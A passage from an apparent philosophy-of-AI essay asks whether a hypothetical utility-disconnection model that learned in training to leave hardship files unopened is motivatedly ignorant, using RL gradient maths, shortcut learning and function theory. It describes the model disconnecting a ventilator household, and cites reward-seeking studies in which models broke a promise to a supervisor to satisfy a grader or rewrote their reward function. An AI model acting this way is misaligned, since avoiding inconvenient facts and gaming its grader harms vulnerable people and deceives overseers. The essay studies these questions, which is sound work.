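Looking loses out in training only because the model sometimes looked and earned less for it. This is easiest to see in a common training method called GRPO, which has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt in a group skipped the file and earned 1, no attempt did better or worse than average, and the group has no effect on how often the model looks. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive the expected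 push from a group of $n$ attempts. For the disconnection model it would be

$$(n-1)\,P(1-P)(b-q-c)$$

This is the earlier gradient multiplied by $n-1$. With groups of eight, fewer than 1% of groups are all looks or all skips when $P = 0.5$, but about 92% are when $P = 0.01$.

A model might also have rarely looked to begin with. If it initially opens one file in 10,000 and training runs for 5,000 attempts, it has about a 61% chance of never opening one. In that case, the finished model skips the files even though looking never lowered its reward. It already had that habit before training, perhaps because few of the texts it learned from describe anyone checking a hardship file. Researchers would need the training logs to distinguish this model from one that used to look and stopped.

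Chen and colleagues had the same problem in reverse. Their models used tools in nearly every attempt, so training gave little evidence of whether they could succeed without them. The researchers fixed this by making at least two of every sixteen attempts tool-free. A utility could force its model to open the file in some attempts, but if the reward stayed the same, the model would only learn faster that looking doesn't increase it.

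Once looking has become rare, the habit of not looking is hard to undo. Suppose the utility realizes its mistake when $P$ has fallen to 1% and introduces a bonus of 0.4, with $q$ still at 0.2 and $c$ at 0. Looking now yields 0.2 more reward than not looking, whereas before it yielded 0.2 less. But the expected gradient is only about 0.002, a twenty-fifth of what it would be at $P = 0.5$, and returning to 50% takes about 540 updates, as many as the fall from 50% to 1% took. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) points out that a rare action gets a large update when it does occur. At $P = 0.01$ looking gets such an update, but only once in a hundred attempts, so the average update is small. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) likewise notes that the probability of an action scales its update under the basic rule.

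A similar asymmetry in people and animals is called the hot stove effect. Learners who avoid whatever has gone badly will correct a mistakenly good impression, because they keep trying the thing, but not a mistakenly bad one. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that this happens even if a bad impression only makes learners try the thing less often. In the paper's example, payoffs vary evenly around zero. Each learner samples two payoffs, then takes ten more if their average was positive but only one more if it was negative. The learner's final estimate is the plain average of every payoff seen, yet these estimates are too low on average, and about 59% are below zero. The learners weigh their evidence fairly and don't want anything in particular to be true, so their bias comes entirely from when they stop sampling.

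Denrell's learner estimates what an option is worth, and that estimate can be wrong, whereas the disconnection model has only $\theta$, which affects how likely the model is to look and need not represent any belief about files.

The model may also get better at a task while it is still trying. Bottman and Oblomkov trained models on logic puzzles in which claiming that a conclusion follows always earned some reward, even without a proof. On puzzles where it didn't follow, the honest answer needed a worked justification and was rewarded only if a checking program accepted it. They set the rewards so that the honest answer initially earned 5% less than the bluff. In all four runs the share of honest answers fell at first, but the model still wrote some justifications and got better at them, and the share recovered to between 68% and 85%. When they instead rewarded honest answers at random,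 at the model's initial success rate, better justifications earned no extra reward and honesty collapsed in every run. The utility's model could not recover this way, because getting better at reading hardship files would only make it stop more often.

### Information that never mattered

A model can also overlook information if ignoring it never lowered its reward in training. Suppose the utility changes the reward so that the model earns it only for correct decisions, and includes every hardship file in the text the model reads. In the training data, each household with medical equipment happens to have a priority code at the top of its file. The model learns to stop a disconnection when it sees the code. Later, a clerk types "ventilator" in a household's notes but forgets the code, and the model disconnects the home.

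Researchers call this shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on data like the training data but fails under other conditions. The researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons in the other two corners, and the network learned the positions instead of the shapes. When the shapes changed places, it did no better than chance. Both rules fit the training pictures, so the network had no way to determine which one the researchers intended. The paper also describes a network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, partly from a metal token on the scan, and how common pneumonia was at that hospital.

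A network that has learned one useful feature may not go on to learn the others. One reason is that frequent features can use up the gradient from which the network would have learned rarer ones, which *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named *gradient starvation*. In ordinary classification training, each example's influence on the weights is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the right answer. At the start $p$ may be 0.5. Once the priority code alone brings it to 0.99, the same file has a fiftieth of the influence, so training on it does little to connect the word "ventilator" with stopping.

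*Gradient Starvation* (2020) works out the mathematics for a simplified network with two features. It also gives an example with two classes of points on a plane. After a slight shift of the points made the classes separable by a straight line, the network relied on the points' horizontal position and ignored their vertical position, even with longer training.

Something similar may happen in reinforcement learning. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked language models as they learned to refuse harmful requests. Over the first 40 steps, refusals became tied to the formatting around the request. They then became increasingly tied to alarming words until about step 100, so the models also refused harmless questions. By then the reward was close to its maximum, and the updates became too weak to teach the models much about what people intended. Liu and colleagues call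 this state "analogous to" gradient starvation and offer the comparison as an intuition. The timing fits their explanation but doesn't prove it.

Starved information may not be entirely missing from a language model. The stars-and-moons network had only its training pictures to learn from, whereas a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about ventilators before it disconnects anyone. The priority code may starve only the link between a representation the model already has and the command to stop. Bottman and Oblomkov's puzzles also suggest that a model can keep a distinction that no longer governs its answers, though the cause there was a reward for bluffing and not a shortcut. Before reinforcement learning, they fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity to detect whether a puzzle's conclusion followed. In ten models that had since collapsed into bluffing,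 the classifier still ranked the two kinds of puzzle correctly 92% to 99% of the time. But the activity had shifted, so with its original cutoff the classifier mislabeled most of the puzzles whose conclusion didn't follow.

Missing the ventilator is therefore a different failure from not opening the file. Reading the notes never put the model at a disadvantage. The notes were redundant as long as the code was there, and training would have treated a line about the customer's favorite color the same way.

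### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only one choice, but real tasks involve many. A model might open the hardship file, look up the unpaid bill, mistype the account number and receive no reward. Methods such as GRPO usually give every step in an attempt the same credit, so training would discourage opening the file along with the typing error. Over many attempts such accidents tend to cancel out, but they slow learning and can push it in the wrong direction for a while. A longer task also gives the model more ways not to see, such as opening the file and reading only the first line.

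The formula also describes averages, but actual training uses samples. Under the basic rule, a rewarded skip makes looking less likely even when looking would earn the same reward. The expected gradient is zero in that case, but a chance run of skips can still start a habit that neither inconvenience nor friction explains. Averages also make recovery look too certain. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that with exact expected updates, the chance of the best action stays above some fixed level and training eventually settles on that action. A model that learns from samples may stop trying the action before this happens. When Bottman and Oblomkov set the honest answer's initial value 7% below the bluff's, only one of two otherwise identical runs recovered.

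The most serious omission in the calculation with the oxygen and grocery homes is generalization. The calculation gave each kind of home its own $P$, as if learning about one had no effect on the other, but in a real network the two share weights. Bottman and Oblomkov measured this effect in one of their models before reinforcement learning and found that an update on one puzzle moved the answer to nearly every other puzzle by about the same amount. They also trained a model to find bugs using only faulty programs. Within 30 steps, it was labeling every correct program faulty, though it had recognized 80% of them as correct before this training.

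If the disconnection model started out like that, with equal numbers of both kinds of home, the strong push away from looking in the oxygen homes would outweigh the weak push toward it in the grocery homes. The average gradient at $P = 0.5$ would be about $-0.056$, so the model would at first look less often for both kinds of home. It would become selective only if it learned to tell the homes apart before it stopped opening files altogether. The habit of not looking could also spread beyond hardship files to safety records or complaints that had never prevented a reward.

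## Is inattention selected by training motivated or merely caused?

If finding a ventilator lowers a model's reward often enough, the model will come to leave hardship files shut. People could reasonably describe this in different ways. Perhaps training merely caused it, because nothing in the model wants the ventilator to stay hidden. Perhaps leaving the files shut has a purpose, because training strengthened the habit for its effect on reward. It could then be like a plant turning toward the sun, which serves an end although the plant has no reason to turn. Or one might call the ignorance motivated only because somebody benefits from it.

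Some of these descriptions are compatible. A plant's turning toward light, for example, has causes and may also have a purpose. But a motive has to be a want or fear about what one would learn, and it has to help explain why one doesn't learn it.

### Somebody benefits

The claim about benefit requires the least of the model. Freedman holds that an incentive can make ignorance motivated even if the ignorant person is unaware of it. By a similar standard, the utility has a reason to want an ignorant model, and we could establish this from its accounts without examining the model.

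But the utility gains the same disconnections whether the model stopped looking because of what it found, stopped because opening files used too many resources, or never looked at all. We therefore can't infer from the benefit which of these happened. If the model never looked, the benefit may not have contributed to its ignorance.

A benefit can still help explain why the ignorance lasts. Companies investigate systems that seem to be failing, and a model that completes every disconnection seems to be working. If the managers notice that it never reads hardship files and decide to leave it alone, its ignorance continues because it suits them, but the motive is theirs rather than the model's.

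### What leaving the file shut is for

An effect can also explain a habit even if nobody wanted that effect. Your nose helps you breathe and holds up your glasses, but only helping you breathe is its function. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, attributes the difference to the nose's history. On the selected-effects theory, which Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander helped to develop, a trait's function is whatever selection favored it for doing. If some biologists are right, for example, zebras have stripes because stripes deterred biting flies.

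The theory also allows for malfunction. A broken arm keeps its function because the function depends on what arms did in the past, not on what this one can do now. Garson calls functions "normative" for this reason, but he doesn't mean anything to do with values or ethics, so a trait could have an appalling function.

This theory distinguishes inconvenience from friction. Suppose some files forced a stop, which is inconvenience. Skipping then earned more on average only because it kept the model from reading things that would have stopped it, so keeping the model ignorant is the function of skipping. If the habit came from friction, because the utility penalized each command, skipping earned more because it avoided the penalty. The model's ignorance was then a by-product and not the function of skipping, just as noses hold up glasses without having that function.

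An effect can be rare and still be the reason selection favored a trait. Millikan's standard example is the sperm cell, whose function is to fertilize an egg although hardly any sperm cells do. So it doesn't matter that most of the skipped files contained nothing important.

Garson offers this as a theory of biological functions and doesn't claim it covers artifacts. Others have extended it to trained networks. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that an arrangement of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss, a number that measures the model's errors in training. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, compares learning to natural selection, because training preserves the combinations of weights that have the right effects and changes those that don't.

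It is harder to say what skipping the file is *for*. Toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving things, and toads with these states caught more flies. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) describes Jerry Fodor's complaint that, if all and only flies are small, dark, moving things, we cannot use biology to decide whether selection favored detecting flies or detecting things that look like that. Similarly, skipping the file kept the model ignorant, kept it from stopping, and raised its reward.

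In the model's case, though, each of these effects leads to the next. Ignorance increased the model's reward only because knowledge would have led it to stop. If it had read about a ventilator and disconnected the home anyway, it would have earned the same reward. Moody-Adams's banker is in a similar position, because she benefits from not hearing about her bank's methods by being able to go on using them.

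An effect can keep something going without being its function. Butlin cites Christopher Boorse's example of a gas hose that keeps leaking because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. It would be absurd to say that the leak's function is to poison repairers. Nicholas Shea avoids this result by listing the processes that create functions, which include natural selection and learning from feedback.

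The model's inattention may persist in both ways. Feedback made looking rare, which leaves training few attempts from which to reverse the habit. The habit therefore lasts partly because, like the leak, it prevents its own correction. On Shea's view, only what the feedback favored would count as a function.

Even so, something can have a function without having a motive. Nobody supposes that a heart has a motive for pumping blood. It can perform that function well or badly, but, as Butlin says, it isn't an agent.

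### Does selection explain what one model does?

Elliott Sober questioned whether selection explains an individual's traits. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), he imagines a classroom that admits only children who can read at third-grade level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read that well, but not why any particular child can. To explain that, we would have to look at the child's own lessons.

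Sober thought that natural selection resembles the admission rule. It may explain why a population consists of long-necked giraffes rather than other, short-necked ones, but not why a particular giraffe has a long neck. Helgeson (2015), in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*, states the claim more carefully as the view that selection doesn't explain why an organism has an adaptation *rather than that same organism's lacking it*. Sober argues that if selection had produced short-necked giraffes instead, this particular giraffe would never have existed.

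If the same were true of training, the rewards would explain why the utility has a model that leaves files shut, but not why this model does so. We would then be wrong to say that the model leaves the file shut because of what looking led to.

Neander and others reject Sober's conclusion about evolution. Helgeson argues that both sides must say what makes an organism in an imaginary history the same individual as an actual one. This is easy when the imaginary history splits from the actual one during the individual's lifetime. A runner who says "if I had trained harder, I might have finished" is plainly talking about herself, because the imaginary runner and the real one share a past.

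A gradient update changes a network that persists through the change, as the runner does through training. If the utility had rewarded justified stops, the same network would have developed differently from the same starting point, and it would now open hardship files. A change of weights doesn't have to create a new model, since people also change when they learn and remain the same people.

Some researchers describe training as selection inside a network. According to *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025), a large network starts with many random weight patterns, and gradient descent amplifies the useful ones and diminishes the rest. Even if this is right, Sober's argument doesn't rule out using selection to explain the whole model's traits. Selection among your immune cells can explain why *you* are immune to measles, because you existed before the selection began and still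 exist afterwards.

His argument does apply when people choose among finished models. Suppose the utility tries ten models for a month and keeps the one that disconnects the most homes, and that model happens never to open hardship files. The trial explains why the utility still uses the model, but not why the model doesn't open the files. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will have similar effects across the industry, as companies copy the designs that do best. Models that overlook inconvenient facts could spread this way even if no training update had discouraged them from looking.

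Looking and skipping also compete inside a single model. Garson (2024) says in *Functions and Populations* that functions arise within a population whose members affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing. The two dispositions seem to meet this condition, since whatever makes the model more likely to skip makes it less likely to look. It's less clear that they are separate things the way two zebras are.

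### The unopened bills

People also form habits from consequences they no longer think about. Imagine a man who was short of money for years. Opening a bill spoiled his evening, while his evenings were pleasant if he dropped it in a drawer instead, and in time he put every bill in the drawer. He has since inherited enough to pay everything he owed, but he still doesn't open his bills.

Whether he has a motive seems to depend on what he feels when he picks up the envelope. If his stomach tightens and he hurries to put it away, he is acting from dread, even if the reason for it is gone. But he may feel nothing and drop the envelope in the drawer the way other people hang up their keys. In that case he once had a motive but now has only the habit it produced.

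The habit may well have a function. Garson thinks that learning by trial and error creates functions, because we can explain an animal's behavior by citing the reward it brings. Millikan allows that learned behavior has functions because she thinks each performance is a kind of copy of earlier ones. Garson doubts that any copying happens here, and widens the theory to cover dispositions that merely outlast their rivals. Roloff reports in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that Garson has since argued that Millikan's theory can't account for conditioned behavior. Both still want to say that such behavior can have a function, but that wouldn't tell us whether the man dreads the envelope.

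Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes offers another way to describe the case. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, he gives the example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse is the *triggering* cause, which makes the cursor move at that moment. The hardware and the programming are the *structuring* causes, which explain why moving the mouse has that effect and not another.

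A bill's arrival triggers the man's trip to the drawer, and years of spoiled evenings structured him to respond that way. For the model, the trigger is the customer's account, and the past rewards are among the structuring causes. In Dretske's view, a motive doesn't have to be part of the trigger, and structuring causes are more than background. He held that reasons explain behavior because what an internal state indicates can help explain why it came to cause that behavior.

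Butlin illustrates the idea with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird has a visual state that correlates with red pellets. It pecks at a red pellet while in that state, the pellet tastes good, and the state comes to cause pecking. For Dretske, behavior counts as action if the system learned to produce it in response to an internal state, and learned this partly *because* that state correlated with some feature of the world. Dretske would say the bird pecks because it thinks there are red pellets in front of it.

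A model that leaves every file unopened needn't have any state that correlates with danger, so nothing about danger governs its behavior. But suppose the model skips only the files of homes with oxygen deliveries, and training linked one of its states to skipping because that state correlated with files that forced a stop. On Dretske's theory, we could then say that the model skips a file because of what it takes to be true of that home.

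That may be too generous. *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) describes a common criticism that Dretske explains why a type of state causes a type of movement, but not what the state's meaning contributes on each occasion. An account of how the man formed his habit may not tell us whether dread sends him to the drawer on a given evening.

Butlin objects instead that Dretske's theory counts too many systems as agents. AlexNet, a program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, learned from labeled examples to answer "panda" when it was in a state that correlated with pandas. It meets Dretske's conditions, but it doesn't seem to pursue anything. Butlin therefore requires that learning be sensitive to how an output changes later inputs, and so to how it affects success over a whole episode. AlexNet doesn't meet this requirement, because its answers don't affect which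 picture comes next.

The disconnection model's commands do affect what it reads next. Leaving the file shut keeps the word "ventilator" out of its input, and training can reinforce the omission because of what follows from it. So on Butlin's account, not looking could be part of what an agent does. But this wouldn't hold for a model that had learned only how often to look or skip. Butlin compares such problems to choosing among slot machines, where a system can learn which machine pays best without learning to use the effects of one choice on the next.

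Even agency of this kind may fall short of acting for a reason. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* distinguishes minimal agency from the agency of systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead, and suggests that such systems may act for reasons. Given this distinction, the comparison with a plant's tropism fits if the account simply triggers a learned disposition to skip, because the omission then serves an end without the model having any reason for it. The comparison fits much less well if the model predicts that opening the file might force it to stop, and leaves the file shut because of that prediction.

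The best evidence that training merely caused the omission would be that the omission persists when the inconvenience is gone. The utility could tell the model that hardship files now affect only the wording of the final letter, but that it must still read them. If the model started opening the files at once, the expected stop was probably part of what had kept it from looking. If it kept leaving them unopened, it would resemble the man who puts bills he can easily pay in the drawer without a thought. A model with one fixed chance of looking can't respond to this change, so "merely caused" seems right for it.

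### Two models with the same weights

Two such models, each with a single number that sets its chance of looking, can end up with the same number even if one was trained by inconvenience and the other by friction. If both then receive the same account and do not open the file, did only the model trained by inconvenience have a motive?

Suppose two trained models are identical now but were rewarded differently during training. If only one has a motive for its inattention, that motive must lie in the past, and no experiment on the finished models could detect it. If both have a motive, or neither does, then the history of rewards doesn't determine whether inattention is motivated.

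History can affect what a thing is. A perfect forgery of a banknote isn't money, because the central bank didn't issue it. So it's reasonable to say that skipping serves to keep the inconvenience model ignorant and to save charges in the friction model. It's less reasonable to say that the models' histories give them different motives. If Burke stays home out of dread, we expect him to behave differently from a man who is merely lazy, at least when the doctor has good news. But the two models would behave alike whatever the news was.

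Defenders of historical functions have faced a similar problem since 1987, when Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, walks and talks as Davidson would but has no history of selection or learning. If functions depend on history, Swampman's heart has no function. If thoughts also get their content from functions, Swampman's thoughts aren't about anything, which *Making AI Intelligible* calls "an arguably bad result".

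Some defenders accept the result. Butlin thinks it is correct to say that a Swampman wouldn't immediately be an agent, and cites Millikan and Shea on the point. Garson's remarks about method suggest a way to defend this position. He thinks the selected-effects theory is best understood either as a theoretical definition, like "water is H2O", or as an analysis of how biologists use the word "function". Either way, it needn't match what ordinary people would say, just as an imaginary liquid that looks and tastes like water doesn't refute the claim that water is H2O.

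This defends a theory of functions better than it defends a theory of motives, because "motive" isn't a technical term of biology. If a Swampman walked up to a doctor's door, trembled and went home, most of us would say it was afraid of what the doctor might tell it. Audi takes a similar view of a self-deceived man's replica.

One can also keep the notion of function without tying it to history. Bence Nanay proposes a modal definition, on which a trait's function depends, roughly, on what the trait would do in somewhat different circumstances. Two identical models in identical surroundings would then have the same functions, even if they were trained differently.

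A developer might use supervised learning, which supplies the correct output for each input, to train a new model to imitate everything the disconnection model does. The new model would leave hardship files shut even though it had never lost a reward for opening one. On Butlin's historical view, this imitator isn't an agent, even if it behaves exactly like the original, because the usefulness of an output affected its training only through the examples it copied. But he thinks a model trained with rewards remains an agent after its weights stop changing, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning.

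The two disconnection models are also less mysterious than Swampman. In a realistic version, both would start as copies of one language model that had already learned about ventilators from text. Even if representations get their content from history, the two models would share nearly all of the relevant history and differ only in the last stretch of training.

That last stretch of training would probably also leave different traces in the models. A language model has billions of weights, and two systems of reward are unlikely to change them all in the same way. A penalty for every command might make a model use fewer commands in general, while forced stops might make it sensitive to signs that a stop is coming. Researchers could look for these differences in the finished models, and the training history would then be evidence about a motive rather than the motive itself.

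A single number gives us no grounds for attributing a motive to one model but not the other. Neither model has anything that responds to what a file might contain, so it seems most sensible to say that neither has a motive.

### Was the inconvenience the right kind of cause?

Wieland might still count the inconvenience model as willfully ignorant, since he requires only that a person fail to consider *p* because considering it is inconvenient for her. Inconvenience did produce this model's habit, but in earlier episodes, where the inconvenient facts concerned other households.

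The delay doesn't obviously make the causal link deviant. Wieland's test is whether the omission is a normal result of the inconvenience, and training normally makes looking rare by rewarding it less. The process doesn't depend on a coincidence or on anything like the friend who hides your phone, and different rewards would have produced a different habit.

A stronger objection is that the link doesn't connect the model's inattention to the particular fact it missed. The model would have left this house's file shut even if the file had been empty, so the fact that someone there depends on a ventilator didn't cause the model to skip it. Wieland's reply about the unanswered phone was that you are willfully ignorant only if you didn't answer because the information was inconvenient. By the same reasoning, a model that skips every file doesn't seem to be willfully ignorant.

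Wieland could loosen his condition to require only that facts of the same kind were inconvenient in the past, that this produced the habit, and that the present fact would be inconvenient too. This gives a plausible verdict on the man with the bills. Before his inheritance, a new bill would have upset him as much as the earlier ones did, so it seems fair to call him willfully ignorant of what he owes. That no longer seems fair after the inheritance, because no bill could upset him.

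A selective model comes closer to meeting the original condition. If someone's illness leads to an oxygen delivery, the delivery leads to a note on the account, and the note leads the model to leave the file shut, then the illness is one cause of the omission. We might say that the model leaves the file shut *because* someone is ill, but training may still have taught it only to respond to a word.

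The phrase "inconvenient *for her*" is harder to apply to a trained model. In all of Wieland's cases, the knowledge is inconvenient because of what a person wants or cares about, as the mother cares about her son. A lost reward isn't clearly inconvenient in this way, because the model may never have processed the reward. So even if the causal link is of the right kind, it may not begin with anything that was inconvenient for the model.

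### Selection that works through desires

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers gave an account of self-deception that combines selection with motive. In his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, he suggested that because animals deceive one another, selection favors those that are good at spotting deceit. This in turn favors some self-deception, since a deceiver that doesn't know the truth is less likely to give itself away.

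Suppose Trivers is right, and consider a salesman who sincerely overrates the cars he sells. People may be prone to such errors partly because ancestors who made them were more persuasive. But the salesman isn't trying to have more descendants. He wants his commission and wants to think of himself as honest, so he doesn't ask the mechanic too many questions. Selection could have produced his bias by changing how such desires affect what people notice and believe.

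The evolutionary benefit therefore isn't his motive, even if it explains why people have motives that work this way. If it were, we would have to say that parents look after their children *in order to* spread their genes. For the same reason, we can't infer from the function of skipping the file that the model had a motive for skipping it.

Trivers's account also suggests that the disconnection model may be missing something like a want. Selection affects the salesman's inquiry through his wish for a commission, whereas an update can directly reduce the model's chance of looking. A more complicated network might develop a general state that favored completing disconnections and made it avoid whatever threatened them. That state might or might not be a desire, but it would at least have the same role between selection and inquiry as the salesman's wish.

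The man with the bills falls between these cases. His habit formed because bills upset him, so conditioning worked through feelings and wants he already had. Training could have rewarded a disconnection in the model without working through anything the model felt or wanted. This is a real difference in how the habits arose, even if the man now passes over an envelope as automatically as the model passes over a file.

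### Whose purpose?

If skipping the file has a purpose, it is hard to say whose. The engineer who wrote the reward may have wanted only lawful disconnections, and the utility made the rule about medical equipment. If so, the habit earned reward while working against what both of them wanted. If the managers had instead designed the training to keep the model ignorant, the purpose would be theirs. The model still wouldn't be refusing to look, just as a horse isn't refusing to look when its driver puts blinkers on it to keep it from seeing the traffic.

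The purpose could also belong to no one. No one designed the zebra's stripes to deter flies, and zebras didn't grow them with that aim. A selected effect may not even need to benefit the system it belongs to, which matters because stripes benefit zebras but it's unclear that skipping files benefits the model. Garson suspects that the idea of selection extends to selfish DNA, which copies itself to other places along the chromosome. Such DNA could have the function of spreading even if the animal that carries it gains nothing.

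Butlin's theory allows that the model may have a purpose of its own. He distinguishes the functions of parts from the goals of whole systems, and argues that reinforcement learning can give a system goals. If so, completing disconnections might be the model's goal in a minimal sense, and leaving the file shut would be a way of achieving it. For a model trained by inconvenience, the ignorance itself would serve that goal. Smith's doctor, by contrast, gained a free evening by not reading his journal, and his ignorance of its contents played no part in that gain.

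But something can serve a goal without anyone choosing it for that reason. A man who wants to lose weight may lose some because his bus stops running and he has to walk to work. The disconnection model's ignorance is less accidental, since training strengthened the habit because of the same effect that served the goal. It still doesn't follow that the model leaves the file shut because it wants to complete the disconnection.

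## What would make the motive the model's own?

The disconnection model earned reward in training whenever it cut off a household. If it now leaves a hardship file unopened because it wants to complete the disconnection, that want must be in the trained model, where it can affect what the model does. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes two meanings of "goal" that matter when people say, as they often do, that such a model has the goal of getting reward. A success metric is the measure a learning process uses to change a system, while a target state is something the system itself acts to bring about. Reward is a success metric, so it could motivate the trained model only if the model had come to pursue reward or something correlated with it.

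### Does the model pursue its reward?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training by reward doesn't generally produce systems that pursue reward. He calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. A disconnection model that optimized reward would log a disconnection and leave the power on, while one that pursued disconnections would cut the power even if the scoring program was down.

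Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can, and each press makes similar actions more likely. The robot's network is computing things about trash at those moments, so such computations gain influence. The robot may later learn what the button does, but training has never strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of the button. Turner replies to the objection that the robot could have been computing "putting trash away leads to reward" from the start. If the room is blue, the robot could just as well have been computing that putting trash away leads to a blue wall, and nobody expects the training to produce a robot that cares about blue walls.

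Turner rejects the common objection that training selects systems for getting high reward and so should produce systems that want it. Turner replies that evolution doesn't work that way either. Trivers's salesman, for example, wants a commission, not descendants. Selecting for reward selects equally strongly for whatever always accompanies it. In the utility's training, high scores always came with completed disconnections and closed accounts, so we can't tell from the scores which of these the model pursues, if any.

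Turner has since withdrawn part of his case. In a later reply on his website, he says he had pictured a system that knows nothing about reward when reinforcement learning begins. A language model has already read about reward before then, so it may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. He still thinks that most of what people call reward hacking doesn't involve tampering with the score. A model that copies the expected answers into its program to pass a test, for example, has found an unintended way to do well. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to nudge Claude toward rewriting its reward function, and Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. He concedes that this doesn't measure how often models choose ordinary actions because they expect a high score.

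In the more recent *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents whatever grades it and acts on its beliefs about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task no matter what and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although keeping the promise meant failing at a coding task.

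The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. With a late version, the copy that had learned that the grader wanted the task finished broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. With an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's behavior therefore depended heavily on what it believed about its grader, and this dependence seems to have grown during training.

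These versions came from a single training run and had received no safety training, so the result may not hold for the models people use. The method can't show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Still, the result shows that a model can act on a representation of what its grader rewards. It doesn't refute TurnTrout's remaining prediction, which is about models that interfere with the reward itself.

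The utility could run a similar experiment by teaching one copy of its model that the grader gives full credit for a justified stop, and another copy that the grader gives credit only for disconnections. If only the second copy didn't open the files, its beliefs about reward would be part of the reason it didn't look.

A model can succeed in training without pursuing reward. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) describe three kinds of model that could score as highly as possible in training. One seeks reward or something close to it. Another has a long-term goal and seeks high scores because they help it gain influence. The third has a patchwork of narrower motivations and rote habits that happens to cover the training tasks. Mallen and Shlegeris expect patchworks to do worse on unfamiliar tasks, so varied training should favor more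 general motivations, but a patchwork may be enough if developers use only a few kinds of reward. The disconnection model's last stretch of training had one task and one reward, so it needed little more than a habit, though it may have kept a more general goal from earlier training.

### When does a system want something?

Even if tests showed that the model leaves a file unopened only when the contents might stop a disconnection, whether it wants to complete disconnections would still depend on what wanting is.

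According to one family of theories, a desire is an internal state that represents an outcome and steers behavior toward it. Fodor's version also requires these states to work roughly as common sense expects, so that someone who wants a drink and believes there is water in the kitchen tends to go there. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents meet this standard. Language agents are programs built around a language model that store their goals and plans as ordinary sentences. Fodor thought people think in an inner language, and *AI Wellbeing* concludes that the inner language of these agents is English.

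The disconnection model might keep a working plan that begins "Goal: clear today's list". That line could be a desire only if it affected what the model does. If researchers changed it to "Goal: find households at risk" and the model went on disconnecting homes as before, the line would not be a desire.

Interpretationists care about behavior instead of inner states. On the rough version of the view in Lederman and Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behavior well. This hypothesis explains the behavior of people well, but not that of apples. Lederman and Mahowald argue that interpretationists should accept it for language models too, because it gives an easier explanation of how a model can coin a name for something new than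 the details of the network do.

On this view, a model that opens no files needn't have any desire, since "it never opens files" predicts its behavior as well as a desire would. But suppose it opened the files that couldn't stop the disconnection, skipped the ones that could, and kept avoiding that information when the utility moved it elsewhere. Then "it wants the disconnection to go through" would predict more of its behavior than any simple rule about files.

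Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, attributes only "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to language models, which leaves open whether they have real ones. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that by this standard even ELIZA quasi-desires to know more about its users. ELIZA was a 1960s chatbot that used pattern matching to turn people's remarks into questions, and Congdon feels that it differs from a language model in more than degree. An interpretationist could reply that a short list of rules predicts ELIZA's questions better than attributing curiosity to it does. Congdon is right that we must eventually decide whether a quasi-desire is a desire, but we don't have to decide that before finding out whether a model avoids certain files or has just stopped opening files in general.

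Some philosophers doubt that current models have any such states. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models can't plausibly have the intentions that would give their words literal meaning. Even if this is right, models could still have simpler goals. A cat stalking a bird has no intentions about the meaning of words, yet it is clearly trying to catch the bird. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) is more permissive. It argues that our ordinary habit of ascribing beliefs and desires to language models gives us some reason to accept that they have them, provided we understand these states in undemanding terms, though it recommends more caution about consciousness.

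Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models represent the world but leave open whether they have desires. They think this depends on whether a model's outputs are stable enough that the best explanation is that they promote its goals. They find the way models play games suggestive but not decisive evidence of this. The same condition applies to the unopened file. If adding a polite greeting to the instructions is enough to make the model open it, then what kept the model from looking was at most a weak desire.

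### A goal that belongs to a character

A language model can write as a pirate in one conversation and as a judge in the next, so any goal it seems to have may belong to a character it is playing. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) compares such a model to a person reading a misleading script aloud, whose performance may deceive a listener even though the strategy came from the script.

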